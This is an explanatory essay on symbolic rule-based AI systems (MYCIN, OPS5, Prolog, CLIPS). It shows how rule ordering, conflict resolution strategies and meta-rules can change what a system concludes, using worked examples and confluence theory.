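# How rule selection, rule ordering and meta-rules shape what symbolic AI systems conclude

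## Rules, facts and the program that applies them

A rule-based system is a computer program that draws conclusions from a list of separate statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then do or conclude this". These statements are usually called production rules. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on Stanford University's medical program MYCIN, Allen Newell of Carnegie-Mellon University seems to have brought production rules into artificial intelligence in the 1960s. In the 1970s the Stanford group used them to build expert systems, programs that give specialist advice on a narrow subject.

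*Rules in Production Systems* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) reproduces one of MYCIN's rules. The rule is roughly that if the patient has a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood), the organism probably entered through the gut, and the culture comes from a normally sterile part of the body, then there is evidence that the organism is bacteroides. A doctor who knows nothing about computers can read this rule and agree or disagree with it.

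An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores rules and facts about the subject. The interpreter, which many authors call the inference engine, is the program that selects rules and applies them. While it runs, the interpreter also needs somewhere to keep the facts of the current case. In a production system this is the working memory, which the rules test and modify. Older papers call it the "data base". Control means everything that determines which rules the interpreter applies, in what order, and when reasoning stops.

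### Forward and backward chaining

Suppose a knowledge base holds two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and someone wants to know about C.

In forward chaining, the interpreter starts from known facts. Given A, it applies the rule whose condition is A and adds B to memory. B satisfies the condition of the other rule, so the interpreter adds C. In backward chaining, the interpreter starts from the question. It looks for a rule that concludes C, which requires B, and then for a rule that concludes B, which requires A. If A is not in memory and no rule concludes it, the program asks the user.

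Either way the argument for C is the same, but the user's experience is quite different, which was one reason MYCIN's builders chose backward chaining. They explain in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that they did not want to teach physicians a special input language or have them type in a patient's details before the program had asked for any. Working backwards from a diagnosis, the program could ask for facts as it needed them, and the physician could usually answer in a word.

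The direction of matching can even change what a program does. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, give a small grammar whose rules allow S to become ABA, A to become A1 or 1, and B to become B0 or 0. An interpreter that starts from S and matches the left-hand sides generates strings such as 101. An interpreter that matches the right-hand sides of the same rules works back from 101 to S, and so recognises which strings belong to the language.

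### A run of two rules

In what Davis and King call a "pure" production system, the rules are in a fixed order. The interpreter goes down the list until it finds a rule whose conditions match the working memory, executes that rule, and starts another cycle on the changed memory. Working memory is the only storage, and no rule can call another.

Davis and King (1975), in *An Overview of Production Systems*, illustrate this with a toy system, PS.ONE, which simplifies a program that Newell used to model human short-term memory. The symbols have no meaning. PS.ONE has two rules:

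- PD1: if memory holds DD and also an expression beginning with EE, put BB at the front.
- PD2: if memory holds XX, put CC at the front, and then DD in front of that.

Memory holds five elements. New elements enter at the front, and when there is no more room, elements at the back are dropped. An element that has just matched a condition moves to the front before the rule adds anything, which roughly imitates the way attention refreshes a memory.

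| Point in the run | Rule executed | Memory, front to back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | QQ, (EE FF), RR, XX, SS |
| After cycle 1 | PD2 | DD, CC, XX, QQ, (EE FF) |
| After cycle 2 | PD1 | BB, DD, (EE FF), CC, XX |

PD1 fails at first because there is no DD. PD2 matches XX, which moves to the front. CC and DD then go in ahead of it, and SS and RR fall off the end. On the next cycle the interpreter tries PD1 again, and it matches because DD is now present and (EE FF) is still there, in last place. Both elements move forward, BB goes in, and QQ drops out.

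PD1 could run only because PD2 had left a DD behind. Neither rule mentions the other.

### Four systems

Working systems differ a good deal in how their interpreters choose, and four of them supply most of the material for what follows.

OPS5 is a forward-chaining production-system language from Carnegie-Mellon, where Charles Forgy, John McDermott, Allen Newell and Michael Rychener designed the first OPS language in 1975. Forgy (1981) wrote in *OPS5 User's Manual* that OPS5 was used mainly in artificial intelligence, expert systems and cognitive psychology.

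A group in Marseilles developed Prolog between 1971 and 1973. Colmerauer and Roussel (1992) recall in *The birth of Prolog* that the group's aim was to process French, not to produce a programming language. A Prolog program consists of clauses, each a fact or a rule, and the interpreter works backwards through them from a question.

Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and colleagues began developing MYCIN at Stanford in 1972 to advise physicians on which drugs to use against bacterial infections. The program chained backwards through about 500 rules. It did well in evaluations, but the planned trial on hospital wards never took place.

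Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give computers common-sense knowledge. Its interpreter relies on specialised reasoners, which numbered 20 in 1989 and over 1,100 by the time of *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023).

### Why rules looked easy to inspect

The Stanford group first tried to put medical knowledge into a semantic network, a web of concepts joined by labelled links, but turned to rules after finding it hard to get even a page or two of a textbook into that form. Asking their medical experts to tell all they knew was useless, because the experts were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. The group succeeded by discussing difficult patients with them, pressing them to justify each decision, and writing down each "nugget" that emerged as one rule.

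*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the experts could examine and criticise rules in that form "without difficulty" and trace poor performance to its source with relative ease. They did not have to think about the order of the rules, because MYCIN normally tried every rule relevant to a hypothesis and did not stop at the first success. The paper is the builders' own account of working with a few physicians, who were often reading rules they had supplied themselves. It is good evidence that a specialist can judge a single rule, but much weaker evidence about whether someone unfamiliar with the rules could judge several hundred.

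In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders say they meant the format to make each rule a piece of knowledge that someone could use, understand or modify independently of the others. They traced the idea to John McCarthy, who in 1958 had asked for programs that people could change by stating new facts to them, without reprogramming. A uniform format also lets the program process its own rules. MYCIN could print them in English to explain a conclusion, and Davis and King point out that a checking program could search for contradictory pairs, such as "if A and B, then C" and "if A and B, then not C".

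MYCIN's procedure for choosing a therapy was at first written as ordinary program code, so it did not appear among the rules. The explanation facility could not justify the choice of drug the way it could justify a diagnosis.

### What happens between the rules

Davis, who had worked on MYCIN himself, wrote with King that even for very simple tasks, the overall behaviour of a production system may not be at all evident "from a simple review of its rules". Their reason, also visible in PS.ONE, is that a rule in a pure production system acts on other rules only through what it leaves in the shared memory, and anything it leaves there may match the conditions of any rule. In a conventional program, one piece of code calls another by name, and a reader can follow the call. To follow a pure production system on paper, a reader has to keep the whole memory in mind and go through the whole rule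 set again at every cycle.

The rules are also modular because no rule calls another, so a programmer can add or delete one without repairing the rest. Since the obscurity has the same cause, it is hard to see how a designer could remove it entirely and keep this convenience.

PS.ONE is small enough to show how much a reader of rules can miss. Leave both rules exactly as they are, and let the interpreter try PD2 before PD1, starting from the top of the list on every cycle. The first cycle goes as before. Then the runs part:

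| After cycle | Memory if PD1 comes first | Memory if PD2 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD, CC, XX, QQ, (EE FF) | DD, CC, XX, QQ, (EE FF) |
| 2 | BB, DD, (EE FF), CC, XX | DD, CC, XX, DD, CC |
| 3 | BB, DD, (EE FF), BB, CC | DD, CC, XX, DD, CC |
| 4 and later | BB, DD, (EE FF), BB, BB | DD, CC, XX, DD, CC |

When PD2 comes first, XX is still in memory on the second cycle, so PD2 runs again, and the symbols it adds push (EE FF) off the end. No rule can bring that expression back, so PD1 never runs and BB never appears. When PD1 comes first, XX disappears on the third cycle instead, and PD2 never runs again. Newell used this sensitivity deliberately. Davis and King report that some of his models of a memory experiment differed only in the order of two rules but behaved very differently.

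Davis and King's larger example is a set of five rules, by Donald Waterman, that adds two single-digit numbers by counting upwards. A conventional procedure for the same job also takes five lines, and one of its opening steps copies one of the numbers into a running total. That step happens only once because of its position in the procedure. The production system doesn't keep track of which steps it has done, so the corresponding rule needs a condition that the number is in memory and a running total is not. This condition is baffling as a statement about addition, and it makes sense only to a reader who already knows what the other rules will do. If the fifth rule is moved to the front, the program does not add at all. The program also writes new rules to save its results. After computing 4 + 2, it has seven additional rules that nobody who approved the original five has read.

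A subtler difficulty is that a perfectly readable rule can omit a condition it depends on. Brachman and Levesque give a set of rules for the number of days in a year, with every exclusion spelled out: 366 if the year is divisible by 400; 365 if it is divisible by 100 and not by 400; 366 if it is divisible by 4 and not by 100; 365 if it is not divisible by 4. Exactly one rule fits any year, so their order is irrelevant. A programmer who knows that the interpreter tries the rules from the top and stops at the first match might delete the exclusions as redundant. The program would still give the right answer for every year, but it would now contain the rule "if the year is divisible by 100, it has 365 days", which is false of the year 2000. A careful inspector would remove that rule, although it does no harm in its current position. If it were kept and somebody later moved the rule for 4 above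 it, the program would give 1900 an extra day. Davis and King call the missing condition, that the earlier rules have failed, implicit context.

The MYCIN physicians were judging rules one at a time, while Davis and King are describing what a whole set does when it runs, so the two accounts don't conflict. Davis and King think backward chaining is the easiest kind of control to follow. In a goal-directed system like MYCIN, they note, the order of the rules is usually unimportant, whereas a forward-chaining system with an elaborate procedure for choosing among matching rules is harder to understand. Logic programming was meant to go further and separate what a program states from how the machine uses it, but Kowalski warns in *The Early Years of Logic Programming* that claims for logic programming in general do not always hold for Prolog.

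We can call the physicians' kind of reading an audit of the assertions. It means reading and approving a system's rules and facts one by one, without examining control. Such an audit is very useful for catching a false medical claim or a mistyped number. But as Davis and King put it, this kind of reading shows less how a production system works than "what it may know". An auditor of PS.ONE could approve both rules without knowing whether BB will ever appear in memory. What would an auditor still not know after approving every rule in a system with hundreds or thousands of rules and a more complicated interpreter?

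## When rule order changes the answer and when it changes only the effort

In some rule bases, the rules and the starting facts together determine every conclusion. An auditor could work out those conclusions without knowing anything about the interpreter, and would lack only an estimate of how long the program will take.

In *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, Kowalski (1979) argued that programmers should aim in general for rule order to affect only the effort needed to reach an answer. He divided an algorithm into a logic component, the knowledge for solving a problem, and a control component, the strategy for using that knowledge, and wrote this as A = L + C. The logic determines what the algorithm means, and the control affects only its efficiency. Two algorithms that combine the same L with different strategies, C1 and C2, solve the same problems with the same results.

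In one of his examples, Zeus is the father of Ares, and Ares is the father of Harmonia. One rule says that a father is a parent, and another says that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Forward chaining derives the two parenthood facts, then concludes that Zeus is Harmonia's grandparent. Backward chaining starts from the question of whether he is, splits it into two questions about parents, and finds that Ares is Zeus's child and Harmonia's parent. Both methods reach the same answer, but they waste different work. Forward chaining may also derive the irrelevant fact that Hera is a parent of Ares, while backward chaining may try to prove that Zeus is somebody's mother.

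The wasted effort can be very large. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, and the first two are both 1. A program that works forwards from this definition reaches the thirtieth number, 832,040, in 28 additions. A program that works backwards gets the same answer, but it computes the twenty-eighth number twice, once for the thirtieth and once for the twenty-ninth, and repeats the smaller numbers many more times, making about 1.7 million function calls in total. If it stores each number the first time it computes it, it also needs only 28 additions.

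The order of conditions within a rule can also affect how much work a program does. Kowalski describes a database of suppliers, parts and deliveries. To find out who supplies pens, a program should look up pens first, and to find out what Jones supplies, it should look up Jones first. The wrong order makes it search through many irrelevant records but produces the same answers.

### The conditions on Kowalski's claim

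Kowalski restricted control, "as a first approximation", to general-purpose strategies that do not affect the meaning of the logic. To that extent, his claim that control does not change the answer is true by definition. But the term usually also covers strategies that can change the answer, and working systems use many of them.

He also allowed programmers to give the interpreter hints about a particular problem, provided that the hints were correct and the interpreter was correctly built. One such hint is that a relation has only one answer for each input, so the interpreter need not look for a second. Suppose a programmer wrongly gives this hint about the children of Zeus, and a user asks for a child of Zeus whose mother is Semele. The interpreter finds Ares, whose mother is not Semele, and stops before reaching Dionysus, who is also in the database and fits. The program gives the wrong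 answer even though every stored fact is true.

The boundary between logic and control can also move, as Kowalski shows with a program that looks for a route through a network. In one version, each link is a rule, such as "if it is possible to go to A, it is possible to go to B", and a search from the starting point is forward chaining. In another version, each link is a fact about two places, and a single rule joins short routes into longer ones. The same search is now backward chaining that solves the first half of each route before the second. One analysis therefore treats as control some of what the other treats as logic, so how much of a program's behaviour an auditor can find in its statements depends on how they are written.

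### Rules that only add facts

Rule order provably makes no difference to the result in a large class of rule bases, those in which no rule deletes or changes a fact or tests whether a fact is absent.

Two interpreters that run such rules on the same starting facts in different orders will finish with the same set of facts, provided each continues until no rule can add anything new. If the first run produced any facts that the second lacks, some rule added the earliest of them. Every fact that rule needed was in memory before the earliest missing fact, so the second interpreter has it too. The rule could therefore add the missing fact in the second run, which contradicts the assumption that the second interpreter had finished. The same argument works with the two runs exchanged.

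Mathematicians call this final set the least fixed point of the rules. A fixed point is a set of facts to which no rule can add anything, and the least one contains only what the starting facts and the rules require. If the starting fact is p and the rules are "if p, add q" and "if r, add t", the least fixed point is {p, q}. The set {p, q, r, t} is also a fixed point, but nothing supports r. In 1976 Maarten van Emden and Kowalski used the least fixed point to define the meaning of simple logic programs of this kind, and showed that it contains exactly the basic facts that follow logically from the program.

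Apt proves a more general theorem in *The Essence of Constraint Propagation*, distilled from earlier work by Patrick and Radhia Cousot. The paper is about methods for narrowing down the possible values of unknowns, but the theorem also covers rules. It requires every step to be inflationary, which for rules means that a step never loses a fact, and monotonic, so that a larger starting set never leads to a smaller result (if x ⊆ y, then f(x) ⊆ f(y)). A run is fair if every step is applied infinitely often. Under these conditions, all fair runs have the same limit, and if one of them stabilizes at the least fixed point, they all do.

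Without fairness, a run may never reach the final answer, as an example from Apt shows. His three steps act on the whole numbers, with infinity added as the largest value. One step adds 1 to even numbers, another adds 1 to odd numbers, and the third turns any number into infinity. A run that alternates between the first two counts upwards forever and never reaches infinity, although the third step would get there at once. A rule-based program can do the same. The rule "if n is a number, then n + 1 is a number" can always add a new fact, and an interpreter that keeps choosing it may never reach the rule that is relevant to the user's question.

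### Three facts and two rules

A single test for absence is enough to make order matter:

- Rule 1: if p, add q.
- Rule 2: if p and q is absent, add s.

Let p mean that an order has arrived from a firm, q that the firm's account is blocked, and s that the warehouse should ship the goods. Memory starts with only p.

| Rule tried first | After one step | Final memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | {p, q} | {p, q} |
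| Rule 2 | {p, s} | {p, q, s} |

If Rule 1 runs first, it adds q, which stops Rule 2 from adding s, and the goods stay in the warehouse. If Rule 2 runs first, it adds s, and Rule 1 then adds q, so the program ships the goods and blocks the account.

Rule 2 never deletes anything, so it is inflationary, but it is not monotonic. It turns {p} into {p, s}, while it leaves the larger set {p, q} unchanged, without s.

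Most people would call {p, q} the right result, because the rules establish that the account is blocked, and s was derived from a test that would fail if the interpreter repeated it at the end. This assumes that "q is absent" means "q will never turn up". Rule 2 can also be read as "q has not turned up yet", which makes {p, q, s} a faithful result. An auditor could approve both rules with the first reading in mind, yet run an interpreter that follows the second.

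### Termination, confluence and Newman's lemma

Researchers who study rewriting, the step-by-step replacement of one expression or state by another, have precise terms for this kind of dependence. For a rule-based program, we can treat each possible content of working memory as a state, and each application of a rule that changes the memory as a step. Christiansen and Kirkeby (2016), in *On Proving Confluence Modulo Equivalence for Constraint Handling Rules*, give the standard definitions:

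- A system terminates if no run can go on for ever.
- It is confluent if, whenever two runs from the same state lead to states y and y′, further steps can bring y and y′ to a common state z.
- It is locally confluent if this holds for any two runs of a single step each.

A run can have zero steps, so y or y′ may already be the common state. Confluence allows at most one final result for each starting state, as *Linear-Logic Based Analysis of Constraint Handling Rules with Disjunction* (2010) points out. Two different final states would need further steps to reach a common state, but a final state has no further steps. A confluent system can also run for ever and produce no final result.

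Checking confluence directly would mean comparing runs of every length. Newman's lemma, proved in 1942, makes this unnecessary for terminating systems, because they are confluent if and only if they are locally confluent. Local confluence requires only that whenever two different steps are possible from a state, the two resulting states can reach a common state.

If a system terminates and is locally confluent, all runs from a given state end in the same final state. To see why, suppose some state were ambiguous, meaning that two runs from it could end differently. Let the first steps of those runs lead to states Y and Z. By local confluence, Y and Z can both reach some state W, and any run from W eventually stops at a final state E. If neither Y nor Z were ambiguous, every run from either would end at E, so the two original runs would have ended in the same state. Y or Z must therefore be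 ambiguous too. The same argument applies to that state, then to one of its successors, and so on, which would produce an endless run. That is impossible in a system that terminates.

Without termination, local confluence does not guarantee confluence. Suppose Ann can approve a file or pass it to Bob, and Bob can reject it or pass it back. This system is locally confluent, because if Ann passes on a file she could have approved, Bob can return it for her to approve, and if Bob returns a file he could have rejected, Ann can pass it back for him to reject. Yet a file that starts with Ann can end up either approved or rejected, and both outcomes are final. This is possible because the file can also go back and forth forever. Gramlich (1995), in *Confluence without Termination via Parallel Critical Pairs*, notes that without termination, confluence can fail even in systems whose rules never overlap.

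In the warehouse example, every run ends after at most two steps. From {p}, a single step can lead to either {p, q} or {p, s}. No rule changes {p, q}, and {p, s} can only become {p, q, s}, where the run ends. The two branches never reach a common state, so the rules are not locally confluent and therefore not confluent.

A third rule can repair them:

- Rule 3: if q and s, delete s.

Now {p, q, s} becomes {p, q}, which the other branch also reaches. Rule 2 cannot add s again, because q is present and no rule removes it. Every run still ends, and {p} is the only state with a choice of steps, so by Newman's lemma the three rules are confluent. The repaired rules delete a fact and still test for absence, which breaks both of the restrictions that guarantee a single result for add-only rules. Those restrictions are therefore not necessary for a single result.

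Sometimes two results differ in a way that doesn't matter. Christiansen and Kirkeby give an example in Constraint Handling Rules, a language whose rules replace some facts with others. Their one-rule program moves separate items into a list. Starting from the items a and b and an empty list, it can finish with [a, b] or [b, a]. These are different lists, so the program is not confluent in the strict sense, but if the list only represents a set, they mean the same thing. For such cases, they use a looser property called confluence modulo equivalence, which requires only that the results be equivalent in a sense specified for the program.

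The same program behaves differently if memory also holds a second list, containing c. Items a and b can now each go into either list, which gives four possible divisions, each a different answer. The program's author assumed there would only ever be one list but did not write that into the rule. Whether a rule base is order-dependent can therefore depend on the starting states its users are likely to give it, as well as on its rules.

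### Five ways for order to reach the result

Outside the safe class of add-only rules, run fairly to the end, order can affect what a program concludes by five routes:

- Deleting or changing facts: two patients are waiting for one free bed, and the rule that assigns it also deletes the fact that it is free, so the patient whom the rule matches first gets the bed.
- Testing for absence: Rule 2 ships the goods if it runs before anything has marked the account as blocked.
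- Stopping at the first answer: a program that has to name one child of Zeus gives Ares or Dionysus, depending on which fact it reaches first.
- Running out of time or depth: a program with a limit of 1,000 steps spends them all on counting and never tries the rule that would have answered the question.
- Acting on the outside world, for instance by asking a user: a patient who has just answered a question about rashes may remember an allergy that she would otherwise have left out.

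Some of these routes are more serious than others for someone who has audited the rules. If a program with add-only rules stops early, at the first answer or at a time limit, every conclusion it has reached still follows from the rules and the starting facts. The auditor can therefore trust a "yes" from such a program, but a "no" is less reliable because the program may not have reached the rule that mattered. Deletion and tests for absence can leave the program with a conclusion whose grounds no longer hold, like the s in {p, q, s}.

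The routes can also combine. Suppose a program searches for q, reaches its time limit, and treats its failure to find q as proof that q is absent. Rule 2 then adds s, which a longer search would have prevented.

The interpreter cannot undo actions in the outside world. Rule 3 makes the final contents of memory the same in either order. But if a lorry had already left for the customer because of s, deleting s from memory would not bring it back, and the two orders would still have different results for the warehouse.

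### Conditions that only the order supplies

Programmers sometimes rely on rule order deliberately. The shortened leap-year rules worked only because of this implicit context, the unstated condition that earlier rules have failed. Davis and King discuss the problem using Moran's VIS, a production system that models how people picture a map. Moran grouped his rules into what he called procedures and fixed the order of the rules within each. He found it natural to write a group of rules for a single goal, and the grouping limited which rules an unstated condition could affect. But he needed extra rules to switch between procedures, and a rule outside the active procedure could not run even when its conditions held.

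Moran wrote that adding any structure to a production system makes the conditions of its rules less explicit, so that they become more concise "at the price of clarity and precision". His program also relied on tags, markers that one rule leaves in memory for another to find. A small mistake with a tag made the program go wrong, and after any change he took a long time to readjust these signals.

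Kowalski observes in his paper that a programmer who knows how the interpreter behaves can write the logic to produce the behaviour he wants. This helps to explain why implicit context is so common. The programmer can easily do this by leaving out a condition that the rule order already takes care of, which saves work for both him and the machine. The control component has then shaped the logic component, but a reader who sees only the logic cannot tell that it has.

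Writing out the missing conditions fully solves the leap-year problem, because arithmetic determines whether 1900 is divisible by 400 and no rule can change that during the run. Rule 2 already states its exclusion explicitly, but order still matters because another rule can add q later. A negative condition is safe from changes of order if nothing that happens during the run can make it false. To check this, an auditor has to look through all the other rules for one that could add the missing fact.

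### The declarative-procedural controversy

In the 1970s, AI researchers argued about whether it made sense to separate knowledge from its use. The University at Buffalo's bibliography of the dispute, *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2008), opens with an essay by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle on the difference between knowing how and knowing that. The declarative side wanted programs to store knowledge as statements, without assuming how they would be used. Patrick Hayes defended this side in *In Defence of Logic* (1977), and Kowalski credits him with first proposing that computation is controlled deduction. On the procedural side, Minsky wanted larger chunks of knowledge, with their factual and procedural contents more closely connected, in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study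 of Knowledge*, held that intelligence depends more on using large amounts of varied knowledge in procedural ways than on a few general principles.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Carl Hewitt's language PLANNER let a programmer turn "p implies q" into an instruction, such as "when p is asserted, assert q" or "when q is the goal, make p a goal". Many people took Hewitt's case for PLANNER as an argument against logic. Kowalski thought it could equally support his own view that an algorithm needs both logic and control, since the two instructions are different uses of one statement. Terry Winograd, who discussed the controversy in 1975, thought production systems were appealing because they could keep pieces of knowledge clearly separate from the process that uses them, provided that rules did not pass elaborate messages to one another. Davis and King likewise thought that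 production rules suit subjects where an expert can state what is true without also specifying when to use it. They also pointed out that one part of a program can execute a production rule as a procedure while another part examines it as if it were a statement of fact. An audit of the assertions treats the rule only as a statement of fact.

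## How OPS5 chooses which rule to fire

PS.ONE's interpreter goes down a fixed list and executes the first rule that matches. In OPS5, any rule can run at any time, and according to Forgy the order in which a programmer enters the rules "is not important". Several rules often match at once, and OPS5 then picks one mainly by the age of the facts they match, although no rule mentions that age.

### The recognise-act cycle

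An OPS5 program repeats a cycle with three phases. In the match phase, the interpreter finds every rule whose conditions hold in working memory. In the conflict resolution phase, it selects one of the matches. In the act phase, it carries out that rule's actions, or "fires" the rule. The program stops when it has nothing left to fire or when a rule executes the `halt` action.

Each fact in working memory has a time tag, a whole number that the interpreter assigns when the fact enters. Newer facts have higher numbers, and no two facts share a number. A rule can modify a fact, which Forgy defines as removing the old fact and adding a new one. The modified fact therefore gets a new time tag and counts as recent, even if most of its contents are old.

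One rule can match in several ways. If a rule needs a customer and an unpaid bill, and memory holds one customer and three unpaid bills, the rule matches in three ways. OPS5 treats each match as a separate instantiation, which consists of the rule's name and the list of facts that satisfy its conditions. All the instantiations at a given moment form the conflict set.

Finding every match from scratch on each cycle would take an enormous amount of computing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Conflict Resolution* explains that OPS5 instead uses Forgy's Rete algorithm to work out only how the last rule's actions changed the conflict set. One command prints the conflict set, and another makes the interpreter print each rule as it fires, with the time tags of the facts it matched. In the Lisp versions, a third command takes the program back by up to 32 cycles. A programmer can therefore see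 which rule fired and which other matching rules did not, but only for the facts in that run.

### LEX and MEA

OPS5 has two conflict resolution strategies, LEX (for "lexicographic") and MEA (for "means-ends analysis"). LEX is the default and has four steps:

1. Discard every instantiation that has already fired. If none is left, stop.
2. Prefer recent facts. The interpreter sorts each instantiation's time tags from highest to lowest and compares the lists position by position. The higher number wins at the first difference. If one list runs out before there is a difference, the longer list wins.
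3. If there is still a tie, prefer the rule whose conditions require more tests, counting each comparison with a constant or a variable.
4. If there is still a tie, choose arbitrarily.

MEA adds a step after the first. It compares only the facts that match each rule's first condition and selects the instantiation in which that fact is newest. It compares the other facts only if there is a tie.

Suppose a bank handles loan applications with two rules:

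- APPROVE: if the goal is to decide, and the credit history is clean, record "approve" and halt.
- REFER: if the goal is to review, and the income is low, record "refer to a loan officer" and halt.

Working memory holds four facts:

| Time tag | Fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | goal: decide |
| 2 | income: low |
| 3 | goal: review |
| 4 | history: clean |

Both rules match. APPROVE uses facts 1 and 4, and REFER uses facts 3 and 2. LEX compares the sorted lists (4, 1) and (3, 2), and since 4 is higher than 3, the bank approves the loan. MEA compares only the goals, which come first in both rules. Since 3 is higher than 1, the bank refers the application to an officer.

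If the clerk had entered the credit history second and the income fourth, the four facts would be the same, but APPROVE's list would be (2, 1) and REFER's would be (4, 3), so REFER would fire under LEX too. Under LEX, the loan decision therefore depends on the order in which the clerk filled in the form. Under MEA, REFER fires with either order.

A correction can have the same effect. If the clerk goes back to the original four facts and modifies the income record, perhaps only to add the employer's name, that fact gets time tag 5. REFER's list becomes (5, 3), which ranks above (4, 1).

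A user chooses between LEX and MEA by typing a command to the interpreter, separately from the rules. Two banks with identical rules and facts could therefore reach different decisions about the same applicant if they chose different strategies.

### What counts as having already fired

The first step of both strategies is called refraction. Without it, a rule that left its own conditions true could keep firing on the same facts forever, and Forgy says that early production systems got stuck in such loops.

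The interpreter discards instantiations that have already fired, so it needs a test for whether two instantiations are the same. Forgy defines them as the same if they belong to the same rule, contain the same list of facts, and were not separated by a time when the instantiation was missing from the conflict set. Two facts are the same only if they have the same time tag.

The third part of the definition covers rules with negated conditions, which require that no fact of a certain kind be in memory. Take the rule "if the machine is running and no operator is present, sound a warning". The rule matches, and the warning sounds. When an operator arrives, the rule stops matching and its instantiation leaves the conflict set. When the operator leaves, the rule matches again on the same list of facts, which contains only the machine's fact, with time tag 1, because a negated condition adds nothing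 to the list. If the definition had only its first two parts, the interpreter would discard this instantiation as a repeat, and the machine would run unattended without a warning. OPS5 counts the instantiation as new because it had left the conflict set.

Refraction doesn't stop every loop. One example is the rule "if an order is late, modify the order to mark it urgent". After the rule fires, the order is still late but has a new time tag, so OPS5 treats the match as a new instantiation and keeps firing the rule. A programmer can prevent this by adding the condition that the order is not yet marked urgent. If the rule instead added a separate reminder and left the order alone, it would fire only once, though the two versions look equally harmless when read as statements about late orders.

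### Edits that change a rule's priority

In ordinary logic, adding a condition to a rule makes it weaker, because it then applies in fewer cases. In OPS5 the extra condition can also move the rule ahead of its competitors. If a fifth fact, "branch: open", is added to the original four with time tag 5, APPROVE still wins under LEX. If someone then adds "and the branch is open" to REFER, its list of time tags becomes (5, 3, 2), and the bank refers the application.

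Under LEX, adding a condition to a rule can never lower the rank of an instantiation that still matches. An ordinary condition adds one time tag to the sorted list. The new tag either displaces one that is no higher or makes the list longer, and both count in the rule's favour. A negated condition does not change the list, but it adds to the number of tests, which can also raise the rank.

That last point affects the warehouse example, in which Rule 1 blocks a firm's account when an order arrives and Rule 2 ships the goods if the account isn't blocked. Both rules match the same single fact, so recency can't separate them. Rule 2 has more tests by Forgy's definition, because it also checks for a block, so OPS5 fires it first. Whoever wrote Rule 2 presumably added that check to hold shipments back, but here it causes OPS5 to ship the goods before blocking the account.

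Under MEA, the order of the conditions within a rule also matters, even though "A and B" and "B and A" mean the same thing when the rule is read as a statement. If APPROVE's conditions are written with the credit history first, MEA compares tag 4 with tag 3 and approves the loan.

The order of a rule's actions has a similar effect. OPS5 carries out the actions in the order they appear, so the last fact that a rule adds is the newest. Suppose the income and credit history are already in memory, and a rule responds to a new application by adding a goal to decide and then a goal to review. The review goal is newer, so both strategies choose REFER. Swapping the two actions makes both choose APPROVE. A programmer who wants OPS5 to work through several goals in order has to add them in reverse.

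### The designers' reasons

Forgy gives three reasons for these strategies. Refraction prevents trivial loops. Recency keeps the program working on its current task, so leftovers from earlier tasks are unlikely to divert it, and MEA strengthens this protection. The preference for more tests favours specialised rules, which match in fewer situations and so are more likely to suit the situations they do match. Together, he argues, these features let programmers add a rule to an existing program and have it fire at the right time. They also make it easy to imitate loops and subroutine calls.

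For the full argument, he refers readers to *Production System Conflict Resolution Strategies*, in which McDermott and Forgy assess single rules for choosing among matches and strategies that combine several. They had in mind programs that must grow and handle many competing, sometimes unexpected demands. They held that such programs need a different kind of support from the interpreter than programs that can be carefully handcrafted for a limited setting. XCON, an OPS5 program that configured computer orders, later became the best-known case of such growth.

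Recency often gives sensible results. In *Stances*, Schunn and Klahr imagine someone shouting "Fire!" while a person is reading. The rules for reading and the rules for dealing with the shout now both match, and a preference for new facts would interrupt the reading. But they conclude that the right order of rules often changes from one task to another, and that neither recency nor specificity predicts the change well. Modellers usually try recency and specificity first because they are fairly simple.

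Specificity also has a problem, because counting tests measures only how detailed a rule is. A rule to give penicillin to adult patients on ward 3 who have a fever needs more tests than a rule to withhold it from patients with an allergy. If both match the same patient record, OPS5 first fires the rule to give penicillin. Preferring the more specific rule makes more sense when it is an exception to the other, with all of the other rule's conditions and at least one more.

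Even when the more specific rule fires first, the general rule can still fire later. Suppose one rule charges full fare for every ticket order and another charges half fare if the passenger is a student. For a student, the half-fare rule fires first because it has more tests. But the full-fare instantiation is still in the conflict set and fires on the next cycle, so the student pays both fares. To prevent this, the half-fare rule could mark the order as paid, but the programmer would also need to give the full-fare rule a condition that the order is unpaid. In the loan example, the halt action prevents the problem by ending the run before the losing rule can fire.

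Other designers gave up some of this convenience. Covrigaru and Kieras (1987) listed conflict resolution among the features that cause "obscure interactions between rules", and described PPS, a production system that makes the control structure explicit. Some systems fire all matching rules together. In Schunn and Klahr's view, this only postpones the decision, because another part of the system must eventually choose a single action.

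### Ties

An ordinary rule can reach the fourth step of LEX, the arbitrary choice, every time it runs. Take the rule "if there are two different people and no team yet, form a team with the first as leader and the second as assistant". Memory holds Ann, with time tag 1, and Bob, with time tag 2. There are two instantiations, one with Ann as leader and one with Bob. Their sorted lists of time tags are both (2, 1), and they have the same number of tests because they come from the same rule, so the interpreter picks one arbitrarily. Firing it creates a team, which removes the other instantiation. Under MEA, Bob always becomes the leader, because his fact is newer.

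Forgy's manual covers three OPS5 interpreters, written in different languages, and he doesn't specify how any of them should make the arbitrary choice. A programmer who tests the team rule on one of them and always sees Ann in charge can't assume the other two will give the same result.

### Rule engines still in use

Later engines kept the conflict set, usually under the name "agenda", and most of them added numeric priorities, which OPS5 lacked.

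CLIPS is a rule-based programming language with an actively maintained manual, now at version 6.4.2. According to CLIPS's *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, the interpreter first compares the rules' salience, a number the programmer can attach to a rule. It then orders rules of equal salience by one of seven strategies. Depth, the default, puts the most recently matched rule first, and breadth puts it last. Complexity puts rules with more tests first, and simplicity puts rules with fewer tests first. The other three strategies are random order and two that come from OPS5, LEX and MEA.

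If CLIPS ran the loan rules with equal salience, after all four facts had entered memory, the strategies would give these results:

| Strategy | Original facts | Income and history swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (default) | APPROVE | REFER |
| Breadth | REFER | APPROVE |
| Simplicity | APPROVE | REFER |
| Complexity | APPROVE | REFER |
| LEX | APPROVE | REFER |
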